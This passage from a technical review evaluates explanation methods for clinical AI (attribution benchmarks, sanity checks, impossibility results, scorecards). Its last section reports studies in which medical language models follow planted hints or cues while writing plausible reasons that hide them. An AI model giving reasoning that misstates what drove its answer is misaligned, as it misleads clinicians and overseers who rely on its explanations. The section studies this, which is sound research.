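Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the sepsis model relies on lactate, and the record also contains the blood's acidity, which carries much of the same information. If engineers delete lactate and retrain, the new model can use acidity instead and stay accurate. ROAR would then suggest that lactate was unimportant, even though the original model depended on it. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. A hospital needs to know about the model it has bought, but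 *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains one particular model.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also describes a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry heatmaps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* is consistent with this. Two methods that produce smooth maps scored slightly better on ROAR than the method the paper proposes, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. Smoothing a heatmap adds no information about the model, so a metric that favours smooth maps is partly measuring something other than how well they explain the model.

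Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so replacing the weights with random numbers changes the explanation too. In a deep network, researchers randomise all the weights at once, or one layer at a time, and compare the heatmaps from before and after. A heatmap that looks the same after all the weights have been randomised cannot be showing what the network learned.

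A second check compares the explanations from a network trained on the real labels with those from a network trained on shuffled ones. The second network can only memorise noise, so its explanations should look different. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that researchers found two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, insensitive to both the model's weights and its training data, even though they did well on other metrics. Their heatmaps could look convincing to a radiologist without helping anyone find a fault in the model.

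These checks can disqualify a method, but they are easy to pass. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because changing the weights would change the numbers.

Engineers can test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know, such as a points-based clinical score. If the method gives weight to an item that the score ignores, it has failed. But success on a simple model may not carry over to a complicated one.

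### Why an attribution can fail to predict the model's behaviour

A nurse who sees that lactate added 0.50 to a patient's risk will probably assume that a slightly lower lactate would mean a slightly lower risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for complex models this inference can be no better than a guess.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people usually count these as strengths.

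Two models whose only input is lactate illustrate the problem. Lactate is scaled to be 0 for the reference patient and 1 for the real patient.

| Lactate | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

By completeness, the attribution for lactate must be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 in both models. But lowering the patient's lactate from 1 to 0.8 reduces the predicted risk in model A and increases it in model B. The attribution is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart.

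Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any patient, any input and any two kinds of nearby behaviour that someone wants to tell apart. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces joined together, which neural networks can easily produce. In the proof, they keep the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and change it further away until the attribution reaches the chosen value.

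They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether, for instance, the model responds to an input. Sensitivity is the chance of noticing a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that there is none. For the worst models in each category,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which also makes 1.

To find out how often trained models behave like the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five of tables, three of images) and explained 20 examples per dataset. They checked whether the attributions correctly showed if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables,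 but no method did well on images. The datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit and abalone, and none came from patient records, so the size of the problem in hospitals is still uncertain.

Attribution methods can still be useful in several cases despite the theorem. They recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, so passing a test on a simple weighted sum is weak evidence that a method will work on a deep network. For a smooth model, the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in the input. Extra knowledge about the data or how the model learned could also rule out the cases where these methods fail. An attribution can still correctly describe how a prediction differs from the baseline, as long as nobody reads it as a forecast of what changing the input would do.

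Bilodeau and colleagues show that running a model many times on altered inputs will reliably reveal whether its output responds to the changes, provided the output cannot jump too suddenly. By their formula, and under the limits in their example, five random changes to one input would detect a meaningful response about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, and they estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark. This supports Babic and colleagues' suggestion that clinicians should be able to alter a patient's values and see how the output changes.

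The same caution applies to a single number from an interpretable model. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old added 0.35 to the log odds of death, but a reader can't tell from that figure alone whether the risk is higher or lower at 87. With an additive model, however, the reader can look at the whole curve for age.

### A framework from FDA scientists

Lago and colleagues propose an order for these checks in medical imaging. Developers first test stability, then plausibility, then faithfulness, all on images they already have. Only explanations that pass all three go on to a study of usefulness, in which clinicians do a task with and without them. This order keeps experts from spending time on explanations that change at random.

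Developers would report the results on a scorecard. The descriptive part covers the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known limitations, and how the developers validated it. The quantitative part gives the scores for each property. A hospital could use the scorecard to see, for example, that a vendor had tested a heatmap on only one kind of scanner.

The researchers tried the first three checks on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were artificial, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. They trained a network to find lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breast tissue, then tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They explained the network with two heatmap methods. Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity inside it, and Ablation CAM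 switches off parts of it to see how much each contributes.

When the researchers lowered the dose or rotated the image, the network's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps shifted noticeably. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this shift. Some of the test conditions were severe, such as a 50-degree rotation, which is far more than a patient moving slightly would cause. Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped better with the true lesions and responded more faithfully when the researchers disturbed the network.

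Lago and colleagues set no minimum scores and say developers must justify their own for each task. They acknowledge that altering images or network weights can reduce accuracy for several reasons, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the explanation correctly showed what the model used. The study did not test whether the explanations were useful.

Checking plausibility before faithfulness is questionable if the aim is to find faults in a model. A heatmap that correctly showed a network relying on X-ray markers would fail the plausibility check and might never be checked for faithfulness. The framework is mainly for clinicians who use a finished device. An engineer looking for shortcuts should check faithfulness first and treat an implausible result as a reason to investigate the model.

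Unlike the scorecard, which keeps the properties separate, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes a single interpretability score for clinical models. One component reflects how simple the model's structure is, and another how accurately methods such as SHAP explain individual predictions. The third combines faithfulness (whether the model identifies the inputs behind a prediction) with plausibility (whether experts would expect those inputs). A model that relies on a shortcut could therefore score lower because its explanation accurately reveals the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on how to combine metrics into one score, and recommend reporting several and comparing each with a random baseline.

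### Whether good scores predict usefulness

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether explanations with better scores help people more. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differed mainly in how they filled in missing inputs. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets, one on health risks in pregnancy and the others on credit, income and fraud. The participants decided whether each case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. The researchers collected 3,735 reviews and adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the experience of the reviewer.

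Four of the eight versions illustrate the results. The human outcomes are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| How missing inputs are filled in | Deletion score (lower is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| From the data, each input separately | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
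| From similar cases | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score of the eight versions, but reviewers found those explanations the most confusing. They also found the version with the sparsest attributions, in the last row, confusing. Across individual cases, better scores on the standard metrics were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

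No version reliably improved accuracy. The estimates are imprecise (standard errors of roughly 0.14 to 0.23), so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But some versions clearly raised confidence, including the one that drew on similar cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see greater confidence without better decisions as a serious risk of automation bias, or over-reliance.

Explanations might be more useful in a hospital than in fraud detection, because a nurse can examine the patient. An explanation could prompt her to repeat a doubtful blood test, for example. The study also provides little evidence about engineers, who use explanations to look for faults in a model rather than to decide single cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the computed metrics as debugging tools and testing usefulness separately with the people who will use the explanations.

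## What benchmarks on clinical data have found

A benchmark runs several explanation methods on the same models and patients and scores them in the same way. On clinical data, popular methods have often given different explanations for the same patient, and some have scored worse than a random ranking of the inputs. Ranking whole models by interpretability has proved even harder.

### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

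In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. Grad-CAM weights the activity in a late layer of the network by its influence on the output. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, perhaps because its maps are coarse.

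This comparison measures plausibility, so a low score could mean either that the explanation is poor or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident. This finding does not show which is the case, since large, obvious disease may be easier both to detect and to highlight.

Other tests have ranked the same methods differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scores each heatmap by keeping only the parts of the X-ray that the heatmap ranks highest, gradually increasing the share kept, and tracking the network's prediction. Higher scores are better.

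| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random selection | 0.683 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Grad-CAM scored best against the radiologists' standard, but on this metric it did worse than picking parts of the image at random. One possible reason is that a random selection gives the network a rough view of the whole scan, while Grad-CAM reveals one patch in detail. The researchers thought that Grad-CAM and XRAI produced more focused heatmaps, and scores on a related metric supported this, so they advise caution with this metric. The caution is sensible, but rejecting a metric because its top-scoring methods look wrong means judging heatmaps by plausibility again.

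Most of these studies cover one type of scan or one family of networks. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compares 11 methods across three kinds of network and ten medical image datasets, because conclusions from a single model or dataset may not apply to others.

### Different explanations for the same patient

Explanation methods also give different results on patient records. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used data from two Australian hospitals to predict which adults on the wards would deteriorate within eight hours and which children would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained a boosted tree model with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces an output back through the network's layers.

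For deterioration, the explanations matched on a patient's most important input in 84% of cases, but on the top two, in either order, in only 20%, and on the top three in under 3%. For readmission, they matched on the top input in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the trees and the network may rely on different inputs. Still, a nurse who sees a list of three reasons can't assume another method would have produced the same list.

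Brankovic and colleagues also compared the top input with the vital sign that later set off the hospital's deterioration alarm. They had to exclude correct warnings whose top input was administrative, such as the patient's length of stay. These made up 37% of correct warnings for the boosted trees with SHAP, 13% for the network with SHAP and 2.7% for the same network with deep Taylor decomposition. For roughly one in ten of the network's correct warnings, the choice of explanation method therefore determined whether staff would see a clinical or an administrative reason.

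An explanation that matches the alarm isn't necessarily faithful to the model. The model could correctly predict trouble from a patient's fast breathing even if low blood pressure later triggers the alarm.

Qureshi and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain the same random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on four public datasets, so that differences between models could not affect the comparison. They measured agreement between the two methods with a rank correlation over each method's top inputs, up to five. They also checked how often the simple model that LIME fits around a patient gave the same yes-or-no answer as the forest.

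| Dataset | Records | LIME–SHAP agreement | Same answer from LIME's model and the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 0.46 | 93% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.16 | 98% |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 0.66 | 92% |

The agreement measure is harsh because it includes the correlation for the top two inputs alone, which drops from 1 to −1 if they are swapped. But the retinopathy result is bad on either measure. The two methods ranked the inputs almost independently, and LIME's simple model contradicted the forest for nearly half the patients. It's hard to see what a doctor could learn from an explanation that reaches the opposite conclusion from the model it is meant to explain.

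SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 for fidelity on all four datasets, while LIME scored 0.79 to 0.89. This does not show that SHAP is better, because Qureshi and colleagues checked only whether the baseline and the attributions add up to the forest's output. They acknowledge that SHAP guarantees this for tree models. A useless method that attributed all of a patient's extra risk to her bed number would also score 1.000. LIME's scores are more informative because they could have been higher or lower.

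SHAP's attributions also changed less than LIME's when the researchers added slight random noise to the records. However, they also added noise to yes-or-no fields, so a symptom that can only be present (1) or absent (0) could have a value of 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not show stability under realistic changes in a patient.

The noise test gave odd results for Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule. The researchers show two rules for what should be the same patient, before and after the noise was added. One applies to people aged 47.5 or under and the other to people over 58. The noise was too small to account for a ten-year difference in age, so the example probably contains a mistake. Anchors also did poorly on the retinopathy data, where its rules at the strictest setting averaged 17 conditions and applied to about 1% of patients.

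### Predictions from hospital records over time

The most thorough recent comparison on hospital records comes from PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical models. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three models for each task: StageNet, a recurrent network that processes a patient's history step by step; a transformer, which uses attention to weigh all parts of the history against each other; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

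They then explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods, as well as a random ranking of the inputs. The methods were LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GIM and the Chefer method. GIM is a gradient method developed for language models. The Chefer method weights a network's attention maps by their gradients, so it could explain only the six of the nine combinations of model and task that used attention.

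For each combination, the researchers compared the methods in pairs on comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency. Adding up their head-to-head results gives these totals:

| Method | Wins against other methods | Wins against random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 25 of 30 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 34 of 42 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 22 of 42 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 14 of 42 | 6 of 9 |
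| GIM | 14 of 42 | 7 of 9 |
| LIME | 11 of 42 | 6 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to the random ranking three times, and GIM lost twice. Some of these losses may have been narrow, since a count of wins doesn't show the margins, but a method that a hospital relies on for safety evidence shouldn't lose to a random ranking. LIME may have done worse because it had only 200 altered copies of each record to learn from. More copies would probably have made it more faithful but slower.

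All three comparisons that DeepLIFT lost involved models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when one part changes, hiding how much that part mattered. Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT in the safety case for their ventilator model, which was a convolutional network, so these losses do not count directly against their results. But they do mean that a method's good results on one kind of network are only weak evidence that it will work well on another.

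The methods also differed in speed. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take roughly three hours. Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible and recommend against using them for deep clinical models. That recommendation is fair for an engineer who wants to audit a whole population repeatedly, but a nurse looking at one alert could wait the eight seconds or so that SHAP takes per sample.

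Since the Chefer method did so well, it matters whether adding attention makes a model less accurate.

| Task and measure | StageNet | StageAttn | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AUROC | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Ketoacidosis, AUROC | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.3% |

Adding attention to StageNet barely changed its performance. AUROC fell by about 0.015 on two tasks, and accuracy on the third fell by less than half a percentage point. The full transformer did far worse on length of stay, which was also the only combination of model and task on which the Chefer method performed poorly.

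These results do not support using attention weights alone as explanations. The Chefer method combines them with gradients, and DeYoung and colleagues, who tested the weights on reports of clinical trials, found them no more faithful than random scores.

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark to fill gaps in earlier ones, including BenchXAI, by Metsch and Hauschild. They say BenchXAI has public code and covers a range of tasks, but leaves out newer attention-based methods and doesn't compare methods across combinations of models and tasks. They are describing a competing benchmark, but the PyHealth results do support the need to compare across combinations. Several methods' scores changed greatly from one model or task to another, and GIM came first only on a model without attention, although its developers designed it for attention.

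### Ranking models by their explanations

A hospital usually chooses between models and gets whatever explanations come with them, so ranking the models themselves would help. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, tried to do this for models that predict death in hospital from clinical notes. The models ranged from logistic regression to BigBird, a relative of the language model BERT that can process long documents. They aimed to find the frontier, which is the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and explanation quality.

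The benchmark used two measures of attribution quality, and lower is better for both. Infidelity is the gap between the change in output that the attributions predict under random noise and the actual change. The other, called local Lipschitz, measures instability as the largest ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in the text.

| Model and explanation | AUROC | Infidelity | Instability |
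|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.793 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.811 | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, its own terms | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Explainable boosting machine, SHAP | 0.765 | 0.0033 | 0.40 |
| Explainable boosting machine, its own terms | 0.765 | 0.0036 | 2.10 |
| BigBird, integrated gradients | 0.836 | 0.0344 | 21.50 |

Naylor and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is less accurate than BigBird but has much better explanations. Their other results make the explanation scores difficult to trust. The random forest, which is too complex to read directly, scores better than both readable models. The readable models' own terms are exactly what those models add up, yet they score worse than SHAP's approximations of them. A metric that scores a correct explanation worse than an approximation cannot reliably show which of two imperfect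 explanations is closer to the truth. The researchers call the infidelity result counterintuitive and say the metric needs more work.

The instability scores differ by a factor of four to five, and part of that difference may come from units. The readable models' terms are in log odds. If SHAP was explaining probabilities, its numbers would be at least four times smaller, because adding 1 to the log odds changes a probability by at most about 0.25. BigBird's score of 21.50 against 0.41 also does not mean that its explanations are 50 times less stable, because its inputs are lists of numbers that stand for words, while the simpler models use word frequencies.

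Other metrics can give an inaccurate model the best scores. Qureshi and colleagues also tested two models that supply their own explanations, the explainable boosting machine and TabNet, a neural network that selects a few inputs for each patient. On the breast cancer data, TabNet scored best for simplicity and stability because its explanations named only about 6 inputs and changed little under noise, but it classified only 43% of the test cases correctly. The boosting machine classified 98% correctly, the highest accuracy of any model on this dataset, but came last for simplicity, with about 28 terms per explanation. Qureshi and colleagues warn readers to check a model's accuracy before crediting it for compact explanations.

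Faithfulness scores can also depend on accuracy. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two versions of a network that looks for at-risk heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs), one using colour images and the other monochrome. The colour version seemed to have more faithful explanations, but it also flagged 85 of 125 at-risk beats, compared with 23 for the monochrome version. Faithfulness scores correlated strongly with the predicted probability (rank correlation 0.91 to 0.96). With one method, the median score was 0.698 for beats that the colour version flagged and −0.092 for those it missed.

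On the 20 beats that both versions got right, the advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Twenty beats is a small sample, but the advantages in stability and in locating the relevant part of the trace remained on these beats for six of the seven methods. Comparisons of models' faithfulness should therefore at least use the same cases, with similar predicted probabilities.

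In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell retrained models 200 times each on resampled data from 25 datasets, only some of them medical, and checked whether each model kept ranking the inputs in the same order. For rankings across a whole dataset, boosted trees with SHAP were the most consistent when the models were inaccurate, and the weights of a logistic regression were the most consistent when the models were accurate. No pairing of model and explanation method was the most consistent in every case. One of their metrics, "trueness", is the share of runs that produced the most common top three inputs, which is only an upper limit on how often the ranking is right.

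### Composite interpretability scores

Some researchers combine several properties into one number. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* describes OpTFM, which scores models pre-trained for use on many tables of data. The four components of its interpretability score are structure, faithfulness, plausibility and stability. For iron deficiency screening, structure has a weight of 4 and the other three each have a weight of 5.

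The weights make no difference to this score because all four interpretability components depend on the same feature, whether the model comes with explainability tools. The OpTFM researchers scored the components from published descriptions rather than measuring them, starting each at 10 and taking off a point for every missing design feature. A model therefore gets either four 10s or four 9s, for a total of 190 or 171, whatever its explanations are like. Seven of the eight leading models got 171. The eighth, SAINT, got 190 because the paper that introduced it presents its attention mechanism as interpretable, a kind of claim that Jacovi and Goldberg say people should check.

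The weights do affect OpTFM's overall ranking, which also covers privacy, fairness, scalability, generalisability and the ability to learn from little data. SAINT came sixth of the eight for iron deficiency and last for heart failure, where scalability counted for more. The choice of evidence affects the ranking even more. TabPFN v2 ranked first on both tasks when the researchers relied on each model's own publication, but fell to 12th and 17th out of 45 after they consulted independent studies.

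The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even when the measurements are perfect. For example, suppose a hospital has scored the explanations of two opaque sepsis models from 0 to 1 on three properties.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stability | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simplicity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Total with weights of 20%, 40% and 40% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

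Model A scores higher than Model B if faithfulness gets more than about 47% of the total weight and stability and simplicity split the rest equally. There is no clinical reason to prefer 50% to 45%, and a vendor could choose whichever figure favours its product. A hospital could instead set a minimum for each property. If it required a faithfulness of at least 0.7, Model B would fail, however simple its explanations were.

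### The lack of a common scale

Minimum scores still don't cover readable models, because these models have no separate explanation to score for faithfulness. Each of the three obvious ways to fill this gap has a problem.

- Leave the score blank, as Qureshi and colleagues do for the boosting machine. The readable model then has no score on the property that matters most for safety.
- Give every readable model a perfect score. This is true in a sense, but it would give the same mark to a six-item points score and to Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, which had 4,456 terms.
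- Calculate the metric anyway, as Naylor and colleagues did, and accept that a model's exact terms may score worse than an approximation of them.

Better formulas are unlikely to solve this, because hospitals want to compare how much people understand. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that even for post-hoc explanations, earlier researchers have documented how the criteria disagree but not what would justify choosing one for a particular use.

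A task that people perform with either kind of model would give both a score in the same units. For example, nurses could review 20 sepsis alerts from each model, half of them false, and decide which to act on. Some nurses would see only the predicted risk, while others would also see the explanation. For a points score, the researchers would hide the individual points from the first group and show them to the second. The results might look like this:

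| | Correct decisions, risk only | Correct decisions, with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Boosted trees with SHAP | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

In these invented figures, nurses do about equally well with either model once they have the explanation, but they gain more from reading the points than from reading the attributions. The middle column would matter more to a hospital choosing a model, and the last column to a researcher comparing explanations.

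Fan and colleagues, Qureshi and colleagues, and Naylor and colleagues did not ask clinicians to use any of the explanations, although Qureshi and colleagues plan to. Studies with clinicians are slow, and each result would apply only to the task and people studied. A ranking based on bedside nurses might not hold for engineers, who would need a different task, such as finding a fault that researchers had planted in both models.

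## Explanations written by clinical language models

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of attributions. For example, it might read the surgical patient's record and write that she probably has sepsis because her lactate has risen and she is breathing faster. This explanation resembles an attribution without the numbers, but software computes an attribution from the model itself, for example by running the model on altered inputs or measuring its gradients. The model generates written reasons word by word, as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached that answer.

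If a language model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning first, and the answer may depend on that text because the model processes what it has already written. The answer may also depend on something the text leaves out. For example, if a doctor wrote "query sepsis" in the notes, the model could take the diagnosis from there and list symptoms that fit, without mentioning the doctor's entry.

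*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which researchers could look inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with internal features that work like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

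Barez and colleagues call a model's written reasoning faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, they leave out no important cause, and the logic is sound. The reasoning does not have to list every internal calculation. They estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers relied on chain-of-thought as an account of how a model works, but the sample is small and a language model classified the papers.

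### Adding a hint

A hint test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Check whether the answer moves to that option, and whether the reasons mention the hint.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a hint that named one option as correct. The models scored 99% to 100% when the hint was right, and usually followed it when it was wrong.

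| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Reasons mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini gave medical arguments for wrong answers without showing that the answers came from a hint. Claude's explanations were more open about the hint, but its answers followed it just as readily.

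A direct statement that option B is correct is close to an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions. Patient records rarely contain such direct statements, though they contain many working diagnoses made by other people. The researchers also searched for mentions of the hint with a text pattern, which could have missed subtle mentions. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

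Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. In earlier research on older models, rearranging the answer options cut accuracy by up to 36%, and the rearrangement never appeared in the models' reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues tried to create a similar bias towards option B, but their models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a fault in one model exists in the next, or that fixing one fault leaves a model with no others.

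### Cutting or editing the reasoning

If a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first, damaging that reasoning should make the answer less accurate. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this with 14 models on up to four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, using 200 from each set. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted filler or swapped two steps, then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models were also tested without writing any reasoning, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher without it.

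Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer does not depend on it. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what the answer does depend on. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer, much as a textbook would.

The question stayed in the prompt, however, so a model could work out the answer again. The test shows that the models could answer without the reasoning, but not that they normally ignore it.

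*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) found much more dependence on the reasoning. The study tested two models that answer questions about medical images, with 1,000 questions each, and focused on the roughly 500 that had a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the tested model's reasoning, for example from "a nodule is present" to "no nodule is present", so that the reasoning implied a different answer. The researchers inserted the edited text in two ways and counted how often the answer changed to match it.

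| Model | Edited text shown as outside evidence | Edited text placed in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-Med's reasoning seemed to matter in either a minority of cases or most of them, depending on how the researchers inserted the text. A single published faithfulness score therefore means little without the exact procedure used to measure it.

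These results do not necessarily contradict those of Xu and colleagues. A model that loses half its reasoning can still work from the question, while a model whose reasoning has been edited to rule out a nodule is pushed towards answering "no". With yes-or-no questions, following the edit may involve little more than repeating a conclusion already in the text. The experiment shows that reasoning can steer these models, but not where the original reasoning came from. A model could arrive at an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it.

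Both models responded least to edits that swapped left and right. A radiologist might therefore read reasoning about one lung followed by an answer that actually concerns the other.

### Changing the clinical facts

Researchers can also change the patient's details instead of the model's reasoning. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

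They made many such edits for 11 open models, reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. Their published percentages imply this breakdown:

| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, but keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model might also take a new fact into account without repeating it. The 16.6% seems to be stronger evidence against the written reasons, because in those cases the answer changed and the reasoning did not indicate why. Some of those changes may have had little to do with medicine, since the models changed their answers about as often after harmless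 edits. The 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The study also included three commercial models, but had no reasoning text from them to compare.

A related test removes the evidence a model cites. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passages that their models quoted as reasons, and about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

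These low figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Without her lactate result, the surgical patient would still have fast breathing and a recent bowel operation, and a sensible doctor would still suspect sepsis. So lactate could be a real reason for the answer even though removing it doesn't change that answer.

Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and produce the justifications afterwards. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, while almost any edit will change an uncertain answer. In their worked example, they count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal changed the answer, but the printed case never mentions the syndrome, so it is unclear what they removed.

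Afolabi and colleagues say that removing passages helped the models more often than it harmed them. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and these groups can differ greatly in size. ChatGPT-5 had got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so its high rate of corrected answers is based on those 8, and its overall accuracy fell by 2 points.

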